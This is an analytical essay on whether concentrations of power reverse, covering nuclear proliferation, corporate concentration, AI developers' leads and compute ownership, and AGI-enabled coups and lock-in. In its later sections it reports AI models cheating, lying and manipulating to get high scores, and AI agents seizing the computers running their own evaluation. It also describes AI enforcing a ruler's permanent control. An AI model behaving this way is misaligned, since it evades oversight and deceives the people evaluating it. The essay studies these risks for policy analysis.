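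Income per person also differs from a state's power over other states, as does total output. China had some fifteen times as many people as Britain in 1850, so its economy was larger, yet Britain had recently defeated it in the First Opium War. Britain could not do that today, although the average Briton is still much richer than the average Chinese person.

### Fewer states, and a small nuclear club

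The historian Charles Tilly estimated in 1975 that Europe had about 500 more or less independent political units in 1500 and about 25 in 1900. Larger states conquered, bought or inherited the smaller ones.

Some of this consolidation outlasted its cause, as in the toy model of hysteresis. Napoleon's victories led to the abolition of most of the Holy Roman Empire's roughly 300 territories. In 1815, the year of his final defeat, the victors put only 39 states into the new German Confederation. The princes who had gained land wanted to keep it, and the rulers they had displaced no longer had armies to take it back.

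Europe now has about 45 states, mainly because the Austro-Hungarian, Ottoman and Russian empires collapsed during or after the First World War and the Soviet Union and Yugoslavia broke up in the 1990s. These breakups partly reversed four centuries of consolidation, but the other 450 or so states that disappeared are unlikely to return. However, no single state ever controlled the whole continent for long.

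Nuclear weapons have spread even less. Nine states have them, 81 years after the first test. South Africa built a few bombs and dismantled them, and Belarus, Kazakhstan and Ukraine gave up the Soviet weapons on their territory.

The United States could not stop the Soviet Union from copying its bomb without a terrible war, but nuclear states have since found it much easier to stop weaker countries. Israel bombed a reactor in Iraq in 1981 and a suspected one in Syria in 2007, and Israel and the United States bombed Iranian nuclear sites in 2025. Treaties, sanctions and promises of protection have probably prevented more programmes than bombing has. A small group can therefore keep others out even when its first member could not, partly because the strongest candidates have already joined.

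### A century of larger American companies

*100 Years of Rising Corporate Concentration* (Kwon, Ma and Zimmermann, 2024) uses US tax statistics that group companies by size. The largest 1% of corporations held 70% of all corporate assets in 1931 and 97% in 2018. The share held by the largest 0.1% rose from 47% to 88%. In manufacturing, where other records go back further, the 100 largest companies held about 20% of assets in 1909 and more than 50% by the 1970s. Most of the increase in services and retail came after that. Overall concentration kept rising even though the government broke up Standard Oil and the Bell System during this period.

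But the top 1% is a large group, and it grew from about 4,600 companies in 1930 to about 58,000 in 2010 as the country's total number of corporations rose from 463,000 to about 5.8 million. Adding many tiny companies could raise the top 1%'s share without any real change among the largest ones. Kwon and colleagues checked for this by measuring the top 1%'s share of the top 10% alone, and found that it had still risen.

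The tax data don't include company names, so they can't be used to tell whether the same companies stayed on top. Kwon and colleagues stress that the data also don't measure market power. If a national chain opens a shop in a town that had only one, national concentration may rise while shoppers in the town gain a choice. Profits as a share of sales show no long-run trend, which is some evidence that large companies have not steadily gained power over prices.

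### Families that recovered their advantages

People who benefited from a concentration, or their descendants, may still do well after it ends. Barone and Mocetti (2021), in *Intergenerational mobility in the very long run*, used surnames to link people in Florence's 1427 tax records with people living there in 2011. They found an earnings elasticity of about 0.04, meaning that if people with one surname earned twice as much as people with another in 1427, those with the first surname earned about 3% more in 2011. The link was stronger for wealth. VoxEU's *What's your (sur)name?* adds that families who worked as lawyers, bankers, doctors, pharmacists or goldsmiths in the fifteenth century are still more likely to do so.

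Three per cent is small, but far more than one would expect after about twenty generations. If each generation passed on half of its advantage, about a millionth of the original advantage would be left. For 4% to survive, each generation has to pass on about 85%. Barone and Mocetti suggest that people in preindustrial Florence hardly moved up or down. A shared surname does not prove descent, and families that died out or left the city are missing from the data, but the result held up when Barone and Mocetti tested for both problems.

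*Persistence Despite Revolutions* (Alesina, Seror and colleagues, 2020) studies a much more violent attempt to remove an elite. China's Communists took land from landlords and rich peasants around 1950, and during the Cultural Revolution (1966–76) they closed schools and kept the children of the old elite out when the schools reopened. The researchers collected county records of land ownership and combined them with a large household survey that recorded the class label officials had given each person's grandparents.

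The revolution reduced inequality at first. The Gini coefficient for land, which is 0 when everyone owns the same amount and 1 when one person owns everything, fell from 0.5 to below 0.1 in the average county. The old elite's children had no more land than their neighbours and, if anything, less schooling. But by 2010 the elite's grandchildren earned 16% more than other people and had 11% more years of schooling.

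Alesina and colleagues doubt that hidden wealth explains this, since the state had confiscated the land and collective farming made it hard to save. They found that the grandchildren did better on reading tests than others with the same schooling, valued effort more and worked longer hours. The differences in attitudes and working hours were larger among those living with their parents and absent among those whose parents had died early. The recovery was also stronger in counties with strong family clans.

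The rebound was far from complete. A grandchild of the old elite had a 14.5% chance of being in the top tenth of earners, compared with 10% if background made no difference. (The comparable figure is 14.1% in the United States and 11.1% in Canada.)

An older Chinese elite regained official positions too. In *People versus Places*, Shiue and Keller (2025) used genealogies from one county, Tongcheng, to follow families through the fall of the Ming dynasty in 1644, when about 16% of China's population died. Men from badly damaged villages were about 30% less likely than others to join the scholar-official elite. Yet their great-great-grandsons were more likely to join it, and over five generations these families more than made up the loss, although their villages remained worse off. The families seem to have put more effort into the civil service examinations, since education, unlike farms,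 could not be destroyed by war.

Much of the new Qing dynasty's local elite came from families that had served the Ming. The Qing emperors had a small bureaucracy and limited tax revenue, so they needed those families to run the countryside. The Chinese Communist Party built its own administration and kept most of the old landlord families out of it. The landlords' grandchildren regained an income advantage but not political power. Similarly, the leading families of republican Florence kept a little money but lost control of the government.

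### The cases side by side

| What a few held | Years until dilution | Cause | What followed | Did concentration return? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nuclear weapons (American monopoly) | 4 (1945–1949) | Soviet copying | Two nuclear states, eventually nine | No |
| Nuclear weapons (small group of states) | Not diluted after 77 | None yet | The group grew slowly | It never ended |
| Water-powered cotton spinning | 21 (1769–1790) until an American mill | Emigrating artisans | Mills in many countries | No |
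| American oil refining | About 30 (1880–1911) | New oilfields, then a court | Several large companies | Partly, through mergers |
| American telephone service | At least 35 (1949–1984) | Legal settlement and regulation | Rival long-distance carriers | Partly, through mergers |
| Computing | About 25 (late 1960s to early 1990s) | Personal computers and clones | Microsoft, then Google and Apple | Yes, under new leaders |
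| Office in autocracies, 1946–2010 | 14 for the median regime | Coups, revolts and elections | More often another autocracy than a democracy | Often |
| High incomes (Britain compared with China) | More than 100 before the gap narrowed | Chinese industrialisation | More rich countries, many still poor | Not so far |
| Statehood in Europe | About 400 (1500–1918) | Collapse of empires | About 45 states | Partly, until 1991 |
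| Land in rural China | Generations, until about 1950 | Revolution | One-party rule | Only a modest income advantage |
| American corporate assets | Not diluted after 87 | None yet | Still rising in 2018 | It never ended |

Whether a concentration has been dispersed can depend entirely on how one describes it. The table lists nuclear weapons both as the fastest reversal and as one of the cases that never ended. The four years of monopoly matter to someone who cares whether one government can dominate the others, but someone who lives in a country without the bomb may care more about the 77 years since.

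### Counting the ones that have not ended

Historians write about Standard Oil and the Soviet bomb partly because a leader lost its dominance, so famous cases make dilution look quicker and more likely than it is. Concentrations that still exist have no end date, so it's easy to leave them out when averaging how long concentrations last.

Counting only the concentrations that have ended can greatly overstate how quickly they end. Suppose five concentrations each ended after 20 years, while five others have each lasted 80 years so far. Counting only the first five gives 5 endings in 100 years of concentrated power, or a 5% chance of ending each year. Counting all ten gives 5 endings in 500 years, or 1%. The estimated time for half of them to end rises from about 14 years to 69.

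The bias can also run the other way. Most companies that dominated a market for three years, and most rebels who held a province for one summer, have been forgotten. If historians counted them all, the average concentration would seem much shorter-lived. The eleven rows above are not a random sample, so they can't provide a yearly rate.

### A few powers, often too late

When a concentration did end, power usually passed to a few others. Two states had nuclear weapons instead of one, and Microsoft replaced IBM. Such a change can count as a reversal, but it may do little for everyone else. For example, American colonists freed themselves from Britain in 1783 and then took most of the continent from its native peoples, who have never got it back.

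Reversals also came too late for many of the people harmed. Mississippi adopted a constitution in 1890 that kept nearly all its Black citizens from voting, and the federal government did not effectively restore their rights until 1965, when a man who had lost his vote at 21 would have been 96. Even the families in Tongcheng recovered only in the sense that their descendants did well a century later. Faster reversals could kill many people. Nazi Germany controlled most of continental Europe for only about four years, but ending its rule took a war that killed tens of millions.

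### Two readings of the record

Almost every reign, dynasty and empire in history has ended, although some concentrations of power still exist. Past concentrations ended in many ways, and experts often failed to foresee the end, as the American forecasts of the Soviet bomb illustrate. So the fact that nobody can now say how a future concentration would end is only weak evidence that it would last.

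If a hundred concentrations chosen at random had all ended, one could be about 95% confident that fewer than 3% of such concentrations are permanent. But that inference covers only concentrations of the same kind, and nobody has ever held power over the whole world. The British Empire at its largest held about a quarter of the world's land and people. In 1942 Germany was still fighting three great powers it had not conquered. Standard Oil faced Texas drillers it did not control and a federal government above it.

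This leads to the other reading, that *the end of past concentrations depended on conditions that may not recur*. Outsiders remained free to copy, compete or fight, and rulers needed many people's help. A worldwide power would by definition have no independent rivals outside it, and none has ever existed, so we can't estimate from history how long one would last.

Outsiders have not always been necessary, though. The Qin dynasty unified China in 221 BC and fell about fifteen years later, with little foreign help, because peasants, the old aristocracy and people it had conscripted to work and fight revolted. The Han dynasty reunited the country by 202 BC and ruled it, with one interruption, for about four centuries. So a power without strong rivals can collapse from within, but a successor may then take its place.

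The choice between the readings matters more than the exact historical rate. Suppose a concentration has a 2% chance of ending each year if the old conditions continue, and a 0.01% chance if they disappear. Someone who thinks the two cases are equally likely should give it a 56% chance of surviving a century and a 45% chance of surviving a thousand years. If better historical research raised the 2% estimate to 5%, those chances would become 50% and 45%. If the estimate stayed at 2% but the person became 90% confident that the old conditions would continue, the chances would fall to 22% and 9%.

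## Leads and catch-up among AI developers

AI developers can still copy each other within months, but five companies own most of the computing power that developers need, and their combined share has been growing. Whether AI capability is spreading or concentrating can therefore depend on how it is measured.

### How long a model stays on top

Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks trends in AI, combines more than 50 benchmarks into one score, the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI). OpenAI's GPT-4 had the highest score for 352 days after its release in March 2023. Anthropic's Claude 3 Opus overtook it in February 2024, and 16 more models had taken the top place by June 2026. Each of these 17 models led for less than 100 days, and the median lead was about seven weeks.

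Epoch AI measures leads by model, though, so a company can stay ahead longer than any one of its models. OpenAI's o1-mini led for 96 days from September 2024, and then OpenAI's o1 led for another 98. The published scores also imply that OpenAI led from 10 June 2025 until the data end in June 2026, except for about three weeks when Google's Gemini 3 Pro was ahead.

The margins were often tiny. In June 2026 OpenAI's GPT-5.5 Pro scored 161.3 and Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 scored 161.0, with an uncertainty range more than ten points wide around each. Epoch AI treats any increase as a change at the top, so some of the changes may be noise. A different set of benchmarks can also produce a different leader. Claude Fable 5 was the top closed model that month on the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index, according to yaroslavvb (2026), in *How far behind is open-source AI?*

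OpenAI was usually first or close to it, but no developer has had a large and lasting lead in published models since GPT-4. Every leader since 2023 has been American. Epoch AI found that Chinese models trailed by 7 months on average, and the gap ranged from 4 to 14 months.

### How far behind open-weight models are

Anyone with the hardware can run an open-weight model, and its developer cannot take it back, so open-weight models are an especially durable form of dilution. For each day from January to May 2026, Epoch AI took the best open-weight model and found the most recent date on which the best model of any kind was not significantly better. The average lag was four months, slightly more than the three months it had found for 2023–2025.

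This test is lenient because an open-weight model counts as having caught up if it beats the older model in at least 5% of random resamplings of the benchmark results. If it must have the higher score outright, the lag is six months. Epoch AI also found an average gap of 8 points. The best score has been rising by about 15 points a year, so 8 points is about six months of progress, which is closer to the lag under the stricter test.

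The true lag may be longer still. Open-weight models tend to do worse on private benchmarks, plausibly because their developers optimise harder for the public ones. Closed developers also don't always release their best models.

In *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) reports how GLM-5.2, which the Chinese company Z.ai released in June 2026, did on the institute's own hacking tests. On 70 short tasks, with five attempts at each, it did about as well as Claude Opus 4.6, which was four months older. In a longer test, models had to attack a simulated company network in 32 steps, which would take a human expert about 20 hours. GLM-5.2 got only as far as Claude Opus 4.5, which was nearly seven months older. AISI had measured lags of 6 to 10 months for most of 2025, so the gap seems to have narrowed, at least on simulated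 networks without active defenders.

But this lag only shows how old the latest leading model is that the follower has matched. It would not change if the leader had made an enormous advance yesterday. AISI therefore warns that its result does not predict whether open-weight models will match Claude Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5, which brought some of the largest jumps in hacking ability it had seen. On the Artificial Analysis index, GLM-5.2 scored 51, matching a closed model from 3.4 months earlier, but Claude Fable 5 had already reached 60. So CAISI, the US government's centre for testing AI models, could call GLM-5.2 "significantly less capable" at hacking than the strongest closed American models without contradicting AISI.

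Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* puts the lag in October at 6–7 months, based on the newer GLM-5.3's results on Epoch's own cyber index. The two organisations use different tests, so this doesn't show that the gap has widened again. A model that is months behind can still be dangerous. GLM-5.3 turned published security fixes for the Firefox browser into working attacks before users had received the fixes, for roughly $1,000 each.

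### Who owns the computing

Ownership of AI computing has become more concentrated. Epoch AI estimates that Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle owned 71% of it at the end of 2025, up from 63% in early 2024. (Stead and Hobbs gave Amazon, Microsoft and Google more than two-thirds between them. That looks too high on this count, because Meta alone owned about 10%.)

By July 2026, Amazon, Google, Meta and Microsoft had announced plans for a combined $735–750 billion in capital spending that year, up from about $640 billion in their January plans, according to Platformonomics' *Follow the CAPEX* (2026). Their combined free cash flow, the money left after such spending, had fallen by 24% in a year, and Amazon's was negative. They may soon need to borrow more or slow their spending.

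The imbalance is greater between countries. According to Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI*, 72% of AI computing power since 2022 has ended up in the United States and about 10% in China. Epoch AI expects the Chinese company Huawei to produce less than 4% as much AI computing power as Nvidia in 2026, and perhaps only 1% as much in 2028 if Huawei cannot buy foreign memory chips. Smuggling makes China's total hard to measure. Epoch AI's median estimate is that smugglers had brought in the equivalent of 660,000 Nvidia H100 chips by the end of 2025, about a third of China's AI computing power, but the number could be anywhere from 290,000 to 1.6 million.

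Comparing countries by their data centres' electricity use would overstate China's computing power. Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger* describes a site in Inner Mongolia with 170 megawatts of power for its computers and computing power equivalent to 81,000 H100 chips, or about 480 per megawatt. OpenAI had the equivalent of about 900 per megawatt at the end of 2025. The Horinger site has 7% of the computing power of the world's largest AI data centre, SpaceX's Colossus 2 in Tennessee.

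The supply of chips depends on even fewer companies. Stanford HAI (2026) reports that Nvidia accounts for over 60% of AI computing, and that the Taiwanese company TSMC makes almost every leading AI chip. (The 83% that Stead and Hobbs reported is Nvidia's share of the chip market by value in one quarter.) Nvidia has a growing rival in Google. Epoch AI's *AI chips* reports that Broadcom's shipments of Google's TPU chips doubled between the second and third quarters of 2026, to the equivalent of 2 million H100s, which is more than OpenAI's entire capacity at the end of 2025. But Google already owned about a quarter of the world's AI computing.

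### Who uses it

Most leading developers rent their computing power. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Owners* therefore lists the chips that OpenAI and Anthropic use under cloud companies such as Microsoft and Amazon. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) estimates the computing power that five leading developers use. The table below shows those estimates beside the ECI score of a strong model that each developer released between February and June 2026.

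| Developer | Computing in use, December 2025 (millions of H100-equivalents) | Model | ECI score |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 1.74 | GPT-5.5 Pro | 161.3 |
| Google DeepMind | 1.58 | Gemini 3.1 Pro | 155.1 |
| Anthropic | 1.19 | Claude Fable 5 | 161.0 |
| Meta | 1.00 | Muse Spark | 154.6 |
| SpaceXAI | 0.62 | Grok 4.3 Beta | 148.9 |

Anthropic almost matched OpenAI's score with about two-thirds of its computing, and it beat Google DeepMind with less than DeepMind had. This suggests that extra computing does not reliably produce a better model, at least among companies that have a great deal of it. The evidence is weak because there are only five developers, DeepMind's computing figure could be anywhere between 1.0 and 2.5 million, and much of the computing is used to serve customers.

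At the end of 2025 these five developers together probably used less than half of the world's AI computing power, but their share may rise quickly. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) describes a scenario in which OpenAI and Anthropic start with 20% of the total and quadruple their computing power every year while the world's triples. The two companies would have about 80% within five years. To keep growing at that pace afterwards, they would need the whole industry to more than double its spending each year, which Epoch AI considers feasible only if AI dramatically speeds up economic growth.

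The lead in hardware changes too. The size of the largest AI data centre has doubled every seven months since August 2024, and Epoch AI lists sites belonging to SpaceX, Amazon, Microsoft and Meta among those that have been the largest. Rivals also rent data centres to each other. Anthropic agreed to pay SpaceX, which develops competing models, up to $15 billion a year for all of the Colossus 1 data centre and part of Colossus 2. Such deals let a developer grow without owning hardware, but the owner can refuse to renew them.

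### How followers keep up with less

A follower can match last year's best model with far less computing than that model's developer used. DeepSeek's V4-Pro scored 149.7 on the ECI in April 2026, almost the same as GPT-5, which had come out eight and a half months earlier. Epoch AI estimates that training V4-Pro took about a seventh as much computing as training GPT-5, though it calls its figure for GPT-5 speculative.

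One reason followers can catch up is that they don't have to repeat all of the leader's research. Epoch AI found that most of OpenAI's research computing in 2024 went on experiments and other work rather than final training runs. A follower can skip many of the failed experiments by learning from the leader's papers and products. It can also spend less on serving customers, which took about half of OpenAI's computing in 2025, when its products had around a billion users.

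Lags between AI developers can be short even when inputs such as chips are concentrated. Years of heavy spending give the leader only a few months' lead in the quality of its published models, but the spending also determines how many copies of a model a company can run. If two companies have equally good models and each copy needs one chip, a company with a million chips can run ten times as many copies as one with 100,000. A comparison of their models would not show this difference, which matters more as AI does more of the work.

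### Models withheld from the public

In 2026 some of the most capable models were not fully available to the public. Anthropic limited access to its Claude Mythos models. OpenAI began releasing GPT-6 Astra in September, but the public version refuses advanced hacking requests. Axios reported that only a small group of testers would get the model's full cyber capabilities. Google initially restricted access to Gemini 4 Argon, which it announced on 30 September, according to 9to5Google. The think tank ORF Middle East wrote that only a few hundred approved organisations could use the American models best at hacking.

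Comparisons of published models understate the leaders' advantage only when leaders keep models private for longer than followers do. Epoch AI's table lists an early version of Claude Mythos Preview but gives it no score, so the model never appears among the 17 leaders. Suppose a leading company uses a model internally for three months before releasing it, and a follower releases an equally good one six months after that. The follower is nine months behind if it released its model immediately, but six if it also kept the model private for three months.

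Withholding a model may also slow copying, because rivals can't train on its outputs or study how it behaves. By June 2026, the best open-weight model had only matched closed models from before Mythos Preview. A newsletter headline that month, which called the debate about Mythos "moot" because of progress in open-weight models, was therefore premature (Uren, 2026). But if open-weight models do catch up in less than a year, restricting access can only delay the spread of a capability.

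Approved access also leaves out most of the organisations that might be attacked. ORF Middle East argues that open models may be the only realistic basis for most states' and businesses' cyber defence in the near term.

### Whether AI is speeding up its own development

Leading developers report that AI does a growing share of their research. Anthropic said in September that Claude "leads" 26% of its AI research and development, up from less than 1% in February. These figures come from ratings by Anthropic's own models. OpenAI said the same month that it had an "automated research intern" that could do well-defined tasks that would take a skilled researcher a few days. Help Net Security reported that people still had to intervene in more than half of the successful tasks lasting four to eight hours.

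If this automation had greatly accelerated progress, the best ECI score should have started to rise much faster than its usual rate since 2024, about 14–15 points a year. A sustained doubling of that rate would mean nearly 30 points a year. The best score rose from 150 for GPT-5 in August 2025 to 161.3 for GPT-5.5 Pro in April 2026, or about 16 points a year, and GPT-6 Astra's 167 in September continued at about the same pace.

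This seems to conflict with METR's November estimate that AI had helped Anthropic improve its models nearly twice as fast. Both could be right if the speed-up was too recent to affect models released by September. Progress might also have slowed otherwise, because each improvement is harder to find than the last. Developers were also using far more hardware, since the computing power of newly sold AI chips has been growing about 2.5-fold a year. The ECI can't separate these effects, and it doesn't measure models that a company keeps to itself.

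### Signs that a lead is feeding itself

If only the leader speeds up, its lead grows in both points and months. Suppose it leads by 6 months when every developer is gaining 15 points a year, which makes its lead 7.5 points. If the leader doubles its pace and the follower doesn't, the lead grows to 22.5 points, or 9 months, after one year and to 37.5 points, or 15 months, after two. If both double their pace, the lead stays at 7.5 points but shrinks to 3 months. Someone tracking only one of these measures could easily confuse a general acceleration with a leader pulling away.

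OpenAI led the ECI for most of the year to June 2026 but ended it only 0.3 points ahead of Anthropic. A longer stay in first place would be less worrying than a margin that grew over several releases and clearly exceeded the uncertainty in the scores, on private tests as well as public ones.

A better model would start a self-reinforcing loop only if it brought its developer more money and hardware. One good model could raise a company's sales for a few months without doing so. Much stronger evidence of a loop would be a company that kept gaining on its rivals in revenue, then in computing and then in model quality.

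The time between a model's first internal use and its public release is also worth tracking. If leading developers kept their best models private for a year instead of a few months, and used most of their computing power for their own research, published scores would be a poor guide to who was ahead. Outside evaluators like those Anthropic has promised to admit could report this delay without revealing how the models work.

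The clearest warning sign would be a leader's ability to stop its rivals from buying what they need. Anthropic can still rent computing power from SpaceX, and OpenAI can choose between several cloud companies. If those suppliers began refusing to serve the leader's competitors, a gap of a few months could become much harder to close.

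## Whether advanced AI would remove the causes of reversal

Today's leading AI developers are close enough together for rivals to catch up, but this does not show that power could still disperse after someone had used far more capable AI to take control. Past concentrations of power ended because soldiers refused orders, leaders died, successors changed their minds, secrets leaked, rivals caught up, or a new technology made the leader's advantage worthless. AGI would affect some of these causes much more than others.

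### Soldiers and workers who refuse

Forethought's *AI-Enabled Coups* argues that a dictator's need for soldiers, officials and workers spreads power through society, and that advanced AI would make it technically feasible to replace these people with systems loyal to one person. It identifies the armed forces as the greatest concern. A head of state could press for military AI that puts his commands above the law, and competition could push armies to adopt it without adequate safeguards.

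A ruler may not need to automate everything. In the earlier example of ten garrison commanders, each refusal led to the next until all ten had refused. If the ruler replaces five of them at random with obedient machines, the refusals stop at the first machine in the sequence, so on average fewer than one commander refuses.

Forethought's *AGI and Lock-in* distinguishes rebellions that a state's own forces join or permit from rebellions that succeed even though those forces consistently oppose them. Loyal AI would prevent the first kind, so rebels would have to defeat a much stronger state by themselves. Kulveit and colleagues argue that strikes would also lose their power if machines did the work.

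Rose Hadshar, a Forethought researcher, told the careers organisation 80,000 Hours that a handful of people might end up controlling the world's important political decisions. That would be a large change from today, when no country earns more than a quarter of world output and no company earns as much as 1%, according to 80,000 Hours' *Extreme power concentration*.

Until machines can also build, repair and supervise other machines, the ruler will still need technicians. Keeping a small group loyal may take little money, but each member is harder to replace than an ordinary soldier and could do more damage by refusing to work. Even if millions of people lost their jobs to AI, a few hundred engineers could still bring down the government. The loss of this check therefore depends on how completely AI can do the particular jobs that keep a ruler in power.

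### Leaders who die

AGI might speed up medical research enough to stop ageing, and AI systems themselves do not age. Researchers disagree about how much this would help rulers. Finnveden and colleagues cite the economist Bryan Caplan, who argues that succession was by far the largest source of ideological change in the communist Soviet Union and China. They also cite a then-unpublished analysis in which the researcher Anders Sandberg found that the average dictator would stay in power only four years longer without ageing.

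Caplan and Sandberg could both be right, because Caplan is concerned with what a regime believes after its leader dies, and Sandberg with how long a leader holds office. Most dictators lose power before old age can remove them. Ageing would matter more if AI had already blocked the other ways of losing power. Suppose a ruler has a 3% chance of dying each year and a 2% chance of losing power in some other way. He has an even chance of lasting about 14 years in office. Without the risk of death, that would rise to about 34 years. If loyal machines had already removed the 2% risk, only death could still end his rule.

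MacAskill imagines that Stalin could have uploaded his mind or trained an AGI to imitate his personality closely, and then filled the Politburo, the police and the army with copies. But Finnveden and colleagues point out that copies of a human brain could come into conflict because each would pursue its own happiness. Each copy of Stalin might want to be in charge, so a ruler would do better with AI designed to serve him.

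Rulers could also design their successors. MacAskill expects most future beings to be AI systems whose makers choose their preferences, and he thinks people may eventually be able to choose their children's preferences too. A dictator would not need to watch citizens he had designed to support him. Even without a dictator, each generation could give the next its own moral views. If people seldom change their minds and moral progress depends on new people replacing old ones, this would remove one source of progress.

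Self-modification technologies would let people make their own beliefs and loyalties permanent. A religious zealot could make his faith immune to evidence, and a party member could prove his loyalty by making it irrevocable. MacAskill thinks social pressure might lead ordinary people to make similar changes. These technologies are more speculative than automated soldiers. Because they mostly preserve beliefs, they would preserve a concentration of power only if the people who used them held power or helped others keep it.

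### A constitution that AI enforces

A ruler who automates the state still has to ensure that the machines keep wanting what he wants. *AGI and Lock-in* argues that somebody could build an institution that stores a goal exactly, has AI systems carry it out and prevents anyone from disrupting them. MacAskill illustrates the idea with a dominant world power that wants to make a constitution permanent:

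1. The rulers train an AGI that understands the constitution and has enforcing it as its goal.
2. They give it the means of enforcement. The AGI could run the government itself. Alternatively, the rulers could build every police and military system to obey the constitution, consult the AGI about unclear cases, and stop anyone from creating forces with other loyalties.
3. They store copies of the AGI's parameters in several places, so that destroying one data centre does not destroy the AGI.
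4. As the working systems learn and change, the rulers reload the original AGI to check that they still have the same goals.

The last step, consulting a stored mind, would be like summoning the ghosts of James Madison and Alexander Hamilton whenever American judges disagreed about the Constitution. A stored mind could think about new cases that a written rule doesn't cover, so the goal could be much more complicated than a list of laws.

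Computers can preserve such a mind very accurately. Suppose each copy of a digit has a 1% chance of being wrong, and the errors are independent. If a computer keeps three copies and uses the majority value, the chance of a wrong answer is about 0.03%. With five copies it is about 0.001%. Better methods achieve the same reliability with less storage. Running each step of a calculation on several machines can protect against errors in a similar way.

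Preserving a goal does not ensure that a system will keep acting on it. An AI that works in the world has to learn, and its values may not be separate from what it learns. It may also start to interpret a word in its goal differently. For instance, a system told to protect democracy might change its idea of what counts as a voter.

Finnveden and colleagues suggest several precautions. The institution could reset a system after each task, and have copies that had learned less supervise those that had learned more. For an important decision, it could start several fresh copies, give each the evidence in a different order, and check whether they agreed. If an argument persistently changed the systems' goals, the institution could avoid exposing them to it. At the extreme, it could stop philosophical or technological progress altogether.

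Finally, the institution would have to survive disasters and enemies. Finnveden and colleagues cite an estimate that natural causes pose an existential risk of about one in 10,000 per century. AI systems would not catch human diseases, and with nuclear power they could keep running after an asteroid or volcano filled the sky with dust. To prevent rebellion, they would need to stop others from building powerful weapons or escaping into space to build a rival civilisation.

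Using AI to watch everybody individually would have been expensive at 2022 prices. Renting eight A100 chips, whose combined speed was probably at least comparable with a human brain's, cost about $10 an hour. Using eight chips to watch each of eight billion people around the clock would have cost about $700 trillion a year, several times world output. But the price of computing has historically fallen by a factor of roughly 6 to 300 per decade. Another such decade would reduce the annual cost to between about $2 trillion and $120 trillion. Finnveden and colleagues doubt that a dominant institution would need such intensive surveillance.

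An institution of this kind could protect either elections or a dictatorship. Finnveden and colleagues note that it might prevent revolutions while letting people change its rules by voting. AI enforcement makes an arrangement harder to undo but does not determine how many people share power under it.

### What this requires

The argument assumes that AI can do every task at least as well and as cheaply as any particular person, and that the institution already has uncontested military and economic dominance. Finnveden and colleagues think such an institution could keep that dominance, but their argument does not show that anyone will acquire it.

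The most important assumption is that people can align AI systems reliably, meaning that the systems pursue the goals their makers intended. Finnveden and colleagues think a ruler would face an easier version of this problem than AI companies do now. He would need only human-level systems, could use slow and expensive methods because he would have no competitors, and could accept systems whose values were only close to his own. Finnveden and colleagues are more confident that AI could preserve a goal and resist disruption than that it would reliably carry the goal out. They know of no credible objection to total stability, but they do not claim to have ruled out every source of drift.

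So far, little evidence suggests that developers have solved even the easier version. In *One of AI's most careful thinkers finally sounds the alarm*, Paul Christiano (2026) argues that current training produces models that pursue high scores and increasingly cheat, lie and manipulate people to get them. Punishing a model for cheating sometimes teaches it to cheat more cleverly, and he thinks no available remedy is reliable yet. In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing took over the computers running their own evaluation. A dictator who relied on such systems would be taking a serious risk.

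If alignment fails, however, power need not return to the public. Finnveden and colleagues think it more likely that misaligned AI systems would rule the world. A milder failure might help people recover power. If a ruler's machines obeyed most orders but sometimes refused, he would face a problem similar to that of unreliable soldiers. But a refusal would help the public only if they could take advantage of it.

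### Whether rulers would try

Even if a permanent institution is feasible, people may not create one. Finnveden and colleagues acknowledge that almost nobody might want an institution they could never change, even after changing their minds. MacAskill thinks some rulers would try to create one, because people have often purged their opponents and clung to power. Someone who expected to live for centuries would also have a selfish reason to secure their position.

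AGI could at first make governments less secure. If it sped up invention and political conflict tenfold, fifty years could contain as many coups and wars as five centuries do now. A regime with a 2% chance of falling each year has about a 36% chance of lasting fifty years. If those fifty years carried the risk of 500, its chance would be about one in 24,000. Finnveden and colleagues argue that rulers might therefore need to make society much more stable just to stay in power for their own lifetimes.

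MacAskill describes a "lock-in escape velocity", in which each secure period gives rulers time to prepare for a longer one. This process could begin with defensive measures, such as surveillance that a government introduces to stop people from making biological weapons and later uses to protect itself. The decisive step could come before the technology for permanent rule exists. MacAskill suggests that America's founders may already have influenced the distant future, if their constitution lasts until AGI and the United States then builds its values into AI-enforced institutions.

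People are already arguing about whether AI should take charge of important decisions. According to thezvi's *Being Against Handoverism*, the policy analyst Dean Ball calls a plan to hand control to AI the industry's "silent consensus". The AI researcher Jan Leike rejects that description, and another, Boaz Barak, wants people to stay in control by using AI to monitor other AI. Handing control to AI would differ from giving a dictator obedient machines, but both would remove the officials and soldiers who might refuse an order.

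### Leaks, rivals and new technology

AI may make leaks more dangerous to a leader, at least initially. A spy who stole a blueprint in the eighteenth century still needed someone like Samuel Slater to make the machines work, but a stolen AGI would provide both the design and the skill to use it. Christiano worries that if a company built a very powerful system and delayed releasing it for safety reasons, the system or the techniques for building it might well leak (thezvi, 2026, *On Dwarkesh Patel's November 2026 Podcast With Paul Christiano*).

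Someone who stole an advanced AI system would still need enough computing power to run it at scale. A government that controlled every large data centre could tolerate many leaks, because nobody else could do much with the stolen systems. It could also reduce leaks by replacing human researchers with AI systems that would not defect. Leaks would therefore probably remain important while several countries had their own chips, but much less so if one government controlled all the hardware.

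Foreign rivals have ended some of the most ambitious regimes, including Hitler's "Thousand-Year Reich," which lasted 12 years. Rivals can also weaken a regime without invading. Caplan argues that Soviet party members lost faith in communism partly because they could see that people elsewhere were richer and happier. A world government would have no foreign rivals. But Finnveden and colleagues claim only that such a government would be feasible if enough of the world wanted it. Forethought's *AGI and World Government* (2026) also describes a possible outcome of AGI in which bottlenecks slow progress and competitors soon catch up.

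Rivals might also survive but lose the ability to overthrow each other if holding territory became much easier than conquering it, a condition MacAskill calls defence-dominance. Castles and trenches gave defenders only a temporary advantage, but he thinks advanced technology could provide a lasting one, especially between distant star systems. Whoever first claimed a star might keep it indefinitely.

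If defence had a lasting advantage over attack, power would stay divided between states, but a dictator within one of them would be harder to remove. If ten countries could all defend themselves perfectly, none could conquer the world or rescue another's citizens.

New technology would stop unseating the powerful if people had already invented everything important, a condition called *technological maturity*. Nobody knows how far away that is, but a dominant power might be safe from new technology much earlier. The printing press helped Protestantism spread because the Catholic Church could not control every press and army in Europe. A government with overwhelming force and as many loyal AI workers as it wanted could adopt a useful invention itself or ban it.

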